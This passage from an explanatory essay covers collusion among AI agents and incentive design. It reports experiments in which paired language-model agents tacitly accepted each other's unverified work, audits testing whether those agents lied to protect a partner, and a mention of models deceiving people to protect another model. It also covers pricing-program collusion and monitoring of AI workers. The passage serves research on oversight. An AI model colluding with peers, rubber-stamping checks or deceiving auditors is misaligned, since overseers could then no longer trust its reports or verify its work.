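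The result does not rule out every fixed goal. An agent that wants points must first discover that accepting work earns them, and the memory wipe erases that discovery. This may be part of what happened with GPT-6-Luna. In a trial with five histories, Cahyono stopped the rewards without telling the GPT-6-Luna agents, then let them remember only their most recent episodes. With two episodes in memory, they immediately stopped accepting each other's work. With five, they accepted it in 24% of the first five episodes and in none of the next five, after the rewarded episodes had dropped out of memory. A self-sustaining convention would have continued, because the agents could still remember accepting work without a reward. GPT-6-Luna needed to remember being rewarded to keep accepting, and since nobody had told the agents that the rewards were over, some may have expected more.

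Different parts of the memory mattered for different models. Deleting the agents' past messages ended mutual acceptance with GPT-6-Luna, cut it to 45% with Gemini and left it at 100% with DeepSeek. Deleting their private reflections had little effect on any of the three.

Cahyono also tested whether the agents had begun to protect each other more generally. An auditor asked each GPT-6-Luna agent whether it had received its partner's complete log, and the partner would lose 10 points if the agent truthfully said no. The agents never lied in 60 answers, although they had accepted 50 of the 60 pieces of work they were asked about. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favor, they accepted faulty work in only 2 of 27 cases. An agent that wanted to protect its partner would likely have lied to the auditor and accepted faulty work more often.

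Removing the cause worked best. Cahyono told pairs that the channel could now carry complete logs, and made one agent's work faulty. The other agent accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none with DeepSeek and 2 with Gemini, about as often as agents with no memory did. Rejecting visibly faulty work is also rewarded whenever verdicts are scored, so this result is consistent with both incentives and a convention that had arisen to get around an impossible rule, but not with a goal of approving whatever the partner submits.

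These results come from pairs that took up the conduct within ten episodes, so they probably overstate how persistent the conduct is in general. For comparison, Luo and colleagues tested a disposition that did come from training. They trained Qwen3.6-27B to base its verdicts on evidence, then gave it the same task with the same points, feedback and memory. Mutual acceptance without the log fell from 65% of episodes to 1%. The trained agents still received feedback that their rejections were wrong, but they kept withholding acceptance, even when paired with an untrained partner that accepted work without the log.

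### Forcing a deviation in an electricity market

Researchers have tested pricing programs for collusion by forcing one program to cut its price. *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020), the best-known early study, found that Q-learning programs kept prices high and retaliated against price cuts. The programs started with no knowledge of the market, could not communicate and had no goal except the profit that their training rewarded, so conduct that looks like a conspiracy does not require a motive to conspire. Later work cited by Cahyono found that such programs stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to the one it trained with. The language models in Cahyono's study, however, kept their habit when they met new partners.

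A high price alone does not show that sellers are colluding. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (August 2026) applied three tests of how a high price persists. They simulated a small power grid with four generators, each run by a program that learned from its own profits and from market prices but could not see its rivals' bids. They trained the programs in 18 versions of the market, which differed in demand, generator costs and whether the power lines had limited capacity. Prices rose furthest above the competitive level when line capacity was limited. The researchers then chose three of these markets in which bids were fairly stable and at least one generator could have gained if it alone had changed its bid.

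The punishment test forced one generator to bid whatever would earn it the most in the current round. If the high prices depend on a threat of punishment, the others should lower their bids, reduce the deviator's profit and later return to their earlier bids. The short-horizon test retrained the programs with almost no memory and almost no weight on future profits, which should make collusion harder to learn. The profitable-deviation test let the generators switch to their best responses one after another. Under collusion, the first to switch should gain at first but end up worse off once the others have responded.

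| Market (all with limited lines) | Punishment | Short horizon | Profitable deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Rivals lowered their bids, then returned | Bids showed no general fall, but punishment disappeared | Early gains, then mostly lower profits |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three rivals lowered their bids, then returned | Bids showed no general fall, but punishment disappeared | Early gains, then lower profits for all |
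| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear punishment | Bids hardly changed, and there was still no punishment | No such pattern |

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the results in the two low-demand markets are consistent with tacit collusion. They attribute the high price in the third to market power, which a generator has when limited transmission lines leave customers no other seller. Prices were above the competitive level in all three markets, and nobody could have distinguished collusion from market power by the prices alone.

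The evidence for collusion is weaker than three positive tests would suggest. If the programs were colluding, bids should have fallen in the short-horizon test, but they did not generally fall in any of the three markets. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count the test in favor of collusion in the low-demand markets because punishment disappeared there. But a program with almost no memory can hardly punish a past deviation, so punishment would have disappeared whatever kept prices high. Bids stayed high without punishment, so market power probably also accounted for much of the price in those markets, as the researchers acknowledge.

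A manager could run the punishment test on a pair of AI workers by making one of them skip a check. In the repeated checking game at a cost of 0.20, an agent that checks only because of the threat of punishment should respond by doing local work for at least a round. If it keeps checking, the threat was not the reason it checked, and a goal or a habit becomes a more likely explanation. The test works only if the agent can see that its partner skipped.

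The negative result in the medium-demand market is hard to interpret. The deviating generator kept its extra profit because nobody punished it, so before the test it had been passing up money it could have taken safely. Neither collusion nor market power explains this. One possible reason is that each program could adjust only the slope of its bids, while the forced deviation could use any bid, so the most profitable bid may have been one the program could not make.

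## Incentives that leave only one equilibrium

An organization can also avoid the ambiguity by scoring its AI workers so that their game has only one equilibrium. Economists call this unique implementation. Like using a scripted partner, it gives a single prediction without a theory of equilibrium selection. But it leaves every agent free to choose, so a manager could use it on a working team.

### Contracts that leave a bad equilibrium in place

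Early theorists of contracts for several agents looked for the lowest pay that makes good work an equilibrium. Demski and Sappington (1984) found in *Optimal incentive contracts with multiple agents* that such a contract can also have a bad equilibrium. In their model, two managers each know privately whether their own costs are high or low. The managers' costs tend to be high or low together, so the owner can save money by basing each manager's pay partly on what the other produces. But in another equilibrium, which both managers prefer, both produce the amount meant for a manager with high costs, whatever their real costs.

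*Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents* (Mookherjee, 1984) raised the same problem for contracts that reward hidden effort. *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012) gives a numerical example with two managers, in which working costs a manager 1 and a manager earns a bonus only by succeeding when the other fails.

| Own effort | Colleague's effort | Chance of the bonus | Payoff, bonus of 10 | Payoff, bonus of 20 |
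|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Shirk | Work | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Work | Shirk | 15% | 0.5 | 2 |
| Shirk | Shirk | 10% | 1 | 2 |

The smallest bonus that makes mutual work an equilibrium is 10. But mutual shirking is also an equilibrium, and it pays each manager 1 instead of the 0 they get from mutual work, so the managers would agree to shirk if they could talk. In the checking game, by contrast, the agents prefer the good equilibrium and so have a common interest in reaching it.

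A bonus just above 20 makes working the dominant strategy, but it doubles the expected pay. It may also be too small if the numbers in the table are slightly off. If the 15% were really 14%, the bonus would have to exceed 25.

### Reports and confessions

Demski and Sappington's remedy was to make honest conduct dominant for one manager, which costs the owner more. Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988) found a way to avoid that cost in *Stopping agents from "cheating"*. The owner offers one manager some extra output levels, and the manager can choose one of them to signal how much the other is cheating. The payments make the intended outcome the only equilibrium, and in that equilibrium the manager doesn't use the extra options.

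In *Unique Implementation of Incentive Contracts with Many Agents*, Ma (1988) extended the approach to hidden effort. If the agents can see one another's actions, as two code reviewers with access to the same logs could, the owner can make the best outcome the only equilibrium. If they cannot, Glover explains, this requires each combination of actions to produce a different pattern of results.

These schemes assume that agents can work through complicated payment rules and that the owner will honor them. Many also rely on a trick that the economist Matthew Jackson criticized in 1992. They eliminate the bad equilibrium by giving the informer an endless series of possible reports, each slightly better for it than the last. The informer then has no best response, which is a weak basis for predicting what a real agent would do.

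Under Glover's alternative, each manager forecasts its own result and earns a tiny reward for accuracy. A manager does best to forecast success if it works and failure if it shirks, so forecasting failure amounts to admitting that it is shirking. A forecast of failure also raises the other manager's bonus from about 10 to about 20. Each manager then gains by working, whatever its colleague does. Since both work, the owner pays only slightly more than under the original contract.

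*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes something similar for AI agents, with immunity for the first one to report collusion. We don't yet know whether agents would respond. The GPT-6-Luna agents in Cahyono's study told an auditor the truth even when their partner lost points as a result, but the models in the peer-preservation experiments deceived people to protect another model.

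### Unequal bonuses and secret ones

An owner can sometimes observe only whether the whole project succeeded. In *Incentives and Discrimination*, Winter (2004) asked how to reward a team in that case so that everyone working is the only equilibrium. Suppose two workers have one task each. A worker who works, at a cost of 1, always completes the task, and a worker who doesn't work completes it half the time. The project succeeds only if both tasks are complete.

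A bonus of 2 each makes it an equilibrium for both workers to work. Both shirking is also an equilibrium, because each then earns 0.50 on average, while a worker who starts working alone earns nothing after the cost of the effort. To remove the shirking equilibrium, the owner can raise one worker's bonus to just above 4, which makes work worthwhile whatever the colleague does. The other worker, knowing this, will work for just over 2.

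Identical workers therefore receive very different pay. In an example from Winter's lecture slides on the result, three workers' costs of effort differ by about a thousandth of a percent, and the best contract pays them roughly 8, 4 and 2. Winter proves that every optimal contract of this kind pays each worker a different amount if and only if each additional worker's effort raises the chance of success by more than the previous worker's did.

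*Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2021) shows that the inequality depends on the bonuses being public. In its scheme, the owner secretly gives the two workers neighboring places in a long ranking. Each worker learns its own place but not whether its colleague is just above or just below it. A worker in the top place receives 4 and works whatever its colleague does. A worker in second place knows there is an even chance that its colleague is in the top place, so it will work for about 2.67. A worker in third place can reason the same way about second place, and so on down the ranking. Both workers nearly always receive about 2.67, so the owner pays about 5.33 in total instead of 6.

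This scheme requires workers to know how the owner assigns places but not to know one another's places. Halac and colleagues note that its advantage disappears if workers can show each other proof of their bonuses. An organization can give AI workers separate instructions, but the agents could reveal them by sharing files or quoting their prompts. The agents must also be able to follow a long chain of reasoning about each other, as in global games.

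Both results assume that one worker's effort raises the chance of success even when the other shirks. In the checking game, one agent's effort doesn't raise that chance unless the other also checks, because the team reward arrives only if both do. So no team reward, however large or unequally divided, can eliminate the equilibrium in which neither agent checks. Winter's method would work if an agent without a warning still avoided the hazard half the time, with team rewards of just over 1.80 for one agent and 0.90 for the other.

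### A bonus for checking

In the original checking game, the manager has to reward the check itself, which requires seeing who checked. Suppose the cost is 0.10 and agent A earns a bonus of 0.46. The table compares a bonus for every check with one that A earns only when its partner, B, works locally.

| A's action | B's action | A's payoff, bonus for every check | A's payoff, bonus for lone checks | B's payoff |
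|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Check | 1.01 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Check | Local | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Local | Check | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Local | Local | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Without a bonus, an agent that checks alone earns 0.45 less than it would from local work. A bonus above 0.45 therefore makes checking dominant for A. Since A will check, B gains 0.05 by checking too. This leaves mutual checking as the only equilibrium and also removes the one in which both agents choose at random.

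A bonus for every check adds 0.46 to the 1.10 that the two agents would otherwise earn together, an increase of 42%. A bonus paid only when one agent checks alone removes the bad equilibrium just as well and costs nothing as long as both agents check. Madmon and Tennenholtz apply the same idea to companies choosing which AI agents to deploy in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. In their example, two companies need their negotiating agents to use the same message format but disagree about which. A promise to compensate any company that adopts the chosen format alone makes adopting it the dominant strategy for both, so both adopt it and no compensation is paid.

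Glover similarly concludes that, to make working a dominant strategy at the lowest cost, an owner should pay an agent most when audits suggest that it worked and its colleague shirked. In the checking game, though, the bonus for checking alone should stay below 0.65. Above that, A would earn more when B skipped its check, so A would have a reason to discourage B from checking.

### What a lasting departure would show

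If B keeps skipping its checks after A starts receiving a bonus, the manager can no longer explain this as an unlucky choice of equilibrium. B may dislike checking by more than 0.05 points. Or B may not be confident enough that A will respond to the bonus, since B should check only if A is more than 90% likely to respond.

The manager can remove that doubt by offering both agents 0.50 for a lone check. If its partner skips, an agent then earns 0.40 by checking and 0.35 by skipping. If its partner checks, it earns 0.55 by checking and 0.50 by skipping. Whatever its partner does, the agent gains 0.05 by checking, so its expectations about the partner no longer matter. An agent that understands the contract and still skips its checks must have a reason worth at least 0.05 points to it.

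A dislike of checking worth less than 0.05 would remain hidden. The manager could estimate a larger dislike by adding a small bonus for every check and raising it until the agent begins to check. If the agent begins at a bonus of 0.10, the dislike is worth about 0.15. Good conduct becomes less informative under this contract, because an agent that checks may care about its partner or may only be collecting points.

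The payoffs must also be the ones the agents are pursuing. Some of the agents Malenfant tested may have pursued the team's average instead of their own payoffs. A bonus of 0.46 for A would work in either case. For agents pursuing the average, a lone check by A would raise it from 0.35 to 0.43, and B would raise it further by checking too. A contract that leaves one equilibrium under several plausible readings of the score is safer than one designed for only one reading.

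Models can also cooperate by mistake when their incentives are against it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximize their own points and tested them on four games in which purely self-interested players should not cooperate. The newer models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never cooperated. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games. In some cases it recognized which action was dominant but chose at random to "stay unpredictable", so its cooperation in those cases isn't evidence of generosity.

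Ten teams that break the contract provide more evidence about the agents' goals than ten that share a bad convention, because when checking is dominant, no convention can make skipping it a best response. But copies of one model could all misread the contract in the same way, so the manager should ask the agents what each combination of actions would earn them, as Malenfant did, before drawing conclusions.

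### Paying for what the organization can see

A bonus for checking rewards whatever the organization records as a check, which in the code-review team might be a log entry for a test that the reviewer ran and ignored. Even a real check may be worthless. Claude Opus 4.8 checked every time when given the prompts from the method that credits only useful checks. By Malenfant's count, those checks improved the result every time in the original version of the task, 25% of the time when the hazard was unrelated to how valuable an option looked, and never when the hazard was always the option that looked least valuable. A bonus for each check would have paid the same amount in all three versions.

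Better monitoring costs money and may need incentives of its own. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models an AI supervisor that sees its workers' performance more clearly the more effort it spends on monitoring. The supervisor is self-interested, so the organization has to reward it for monitoring carefully. If the only evidence that it did so is its own report, the organization has the same problem with the supervisor that it had with the workers.

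Penalties need the same information. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations in which pricing programs learned to collude. When the researchers penalized any program whose price exceeded the market average, collusion fell toward zero as the penalty grew. But Idowu and colleagues point out that it can be hard to tell which agents are responsible for a coordinated outcome, and that a developer could escape a penalty by redeploying a slightly altered copy.

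Unequal bonuses can also distort later decisions. If only A earns a bonus of 0.46 for every check, A scores 1.01 and B scores 0.55 for identical work. An organization that keeps and copies its top scorers would then select whichever agent happened to receive the bonus.

### New equilibria from repetition

The equilibrium is unique only for a single round. If the two agents with the lone-check bonus of 0.50 play repeatedly, they could both check every other round and work locally in the off rounds, with the rule that if either checks in an off round, the next round is an off round too. Checking in an off round gains an agent 0.05 but delays the better round, so this pattern is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least one third. Permanent neglect is no longer an equilibrium, because an agent can guarantee itself 0.40 by checking.

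Both agents would do better by checking every time, so they have no reason to seek out this pattern, though they could still end up in it. If they knew which round was last, the same argument that ruled out checking at a cost of 0.20 would rule out this pattern too.

Contracts that compare agents with each other are more dangerous, because repetition can make collusion attractive. Owners use such comparisons to filter out luck that affects everyone. Suppose each of two managers succeeds 80% of the time by working, at a cost of 1, and 20% of the time by shirking. Each earns 8.33 for succeeding when the other fails. In a single round, working is the dominant strategy, and if both work, each averages 0.33 after the cost of working. But if the rounds repeat and they take turns, with one working while the other shirks, each averages 2.33 per round. Glover describes such turn-taking as a natural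 form of collusion under relative pay.

Repetition can also help the owner. Glover describes contracts that reward the team's joint result and leave the agents to discipline one another, which works when they can see each other's effort and expect to keep working together. Such a contract needs several equilibria, because the agents discipline one another by threatening to switch to a bad one. It may be the cheaper way to get good work, but lapses under it are weaker evidence of the agents' goals.

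### Mediators, messages and assigned roles

Some remedies steer agents toward a good equilibrium without removing the bad one. Messages alone are the weakest, because an agent that plans to work locally still gains by promising to check. Assigning roles works better when the job needs a division of labor. In the version of the game where one check uncovers both hazards, a coin flip could decide who reviews each round. Each agent would do best to follow the assignment and would average 0.625, compared with 0.40 if both chose at random. Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss such devices, which economists call correlation devices. Agents could still ignore the coin and settle on the same one always reviewing.

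A mediator is an outside party to which agents can delegate their decisions, and whose plan they know in advance. In the original checking game, it could promise to check for both agents if both delegate, and to do local work for an agent that delegates alone. An agent then risks nothing by delegating instead of working locally. It earns 0.55 instead of 0.35 if its partner also delegates, and the same as it would by working locally if its partner doesn't. Both agents refusing to delegate and working locally is still an equilibrium, but an agent no longer has to be 90% sure of its partner to leave it.

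Tewolde and colleagues compared mediators with repetition, reputation and contracts. Under a contract, players agree to pay one another depending on what each does. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what players earn if nobody cooperates and 100% if everybody does. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

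| Mechanism | All models equally common | After higher-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, with the partner's past actions | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, with past partners' histories too | 23% | not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that every mechanism in the table, except the simpler version of the second kind of reputation, can support full cooperation as an equilibrium in which all threats are believable. They have a slightly weaker result for that version. They also note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. The differences in the table therefore reflect how the models chose among the available outcomes and how well they understood the mechanisms.

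A contract can make cooperation dominant once everyone has signed it. In the checking game, the two agents could agree that an agent that skips a check while its partner checks must pay the partner 0.46. Checking would then be dominant for both, at no cost to the organization. The bad equilibrium remains only at the signing stage, where each agent may refuse to sign because it expects the other to refuse.

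The ranking may not carry over to teams whose problem is coordination. Tewolde and colleagues also tested a stag hunt, which is like the checking game at a cost of 0.10. Without any mechanism, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to play the better equilibrium. Every mechanism except contracts solved the problem for GPT-4o and for Qwen3-30B, a small model with public weights. Contracts may have been too complicated for these two models. A manager who only wants more checking might therefore start with a mediator. But if the agents refuse to delegate and keep neglecting their checks, the manager still cannot tell whether they have a goal of their own or each expects the other to refuse.
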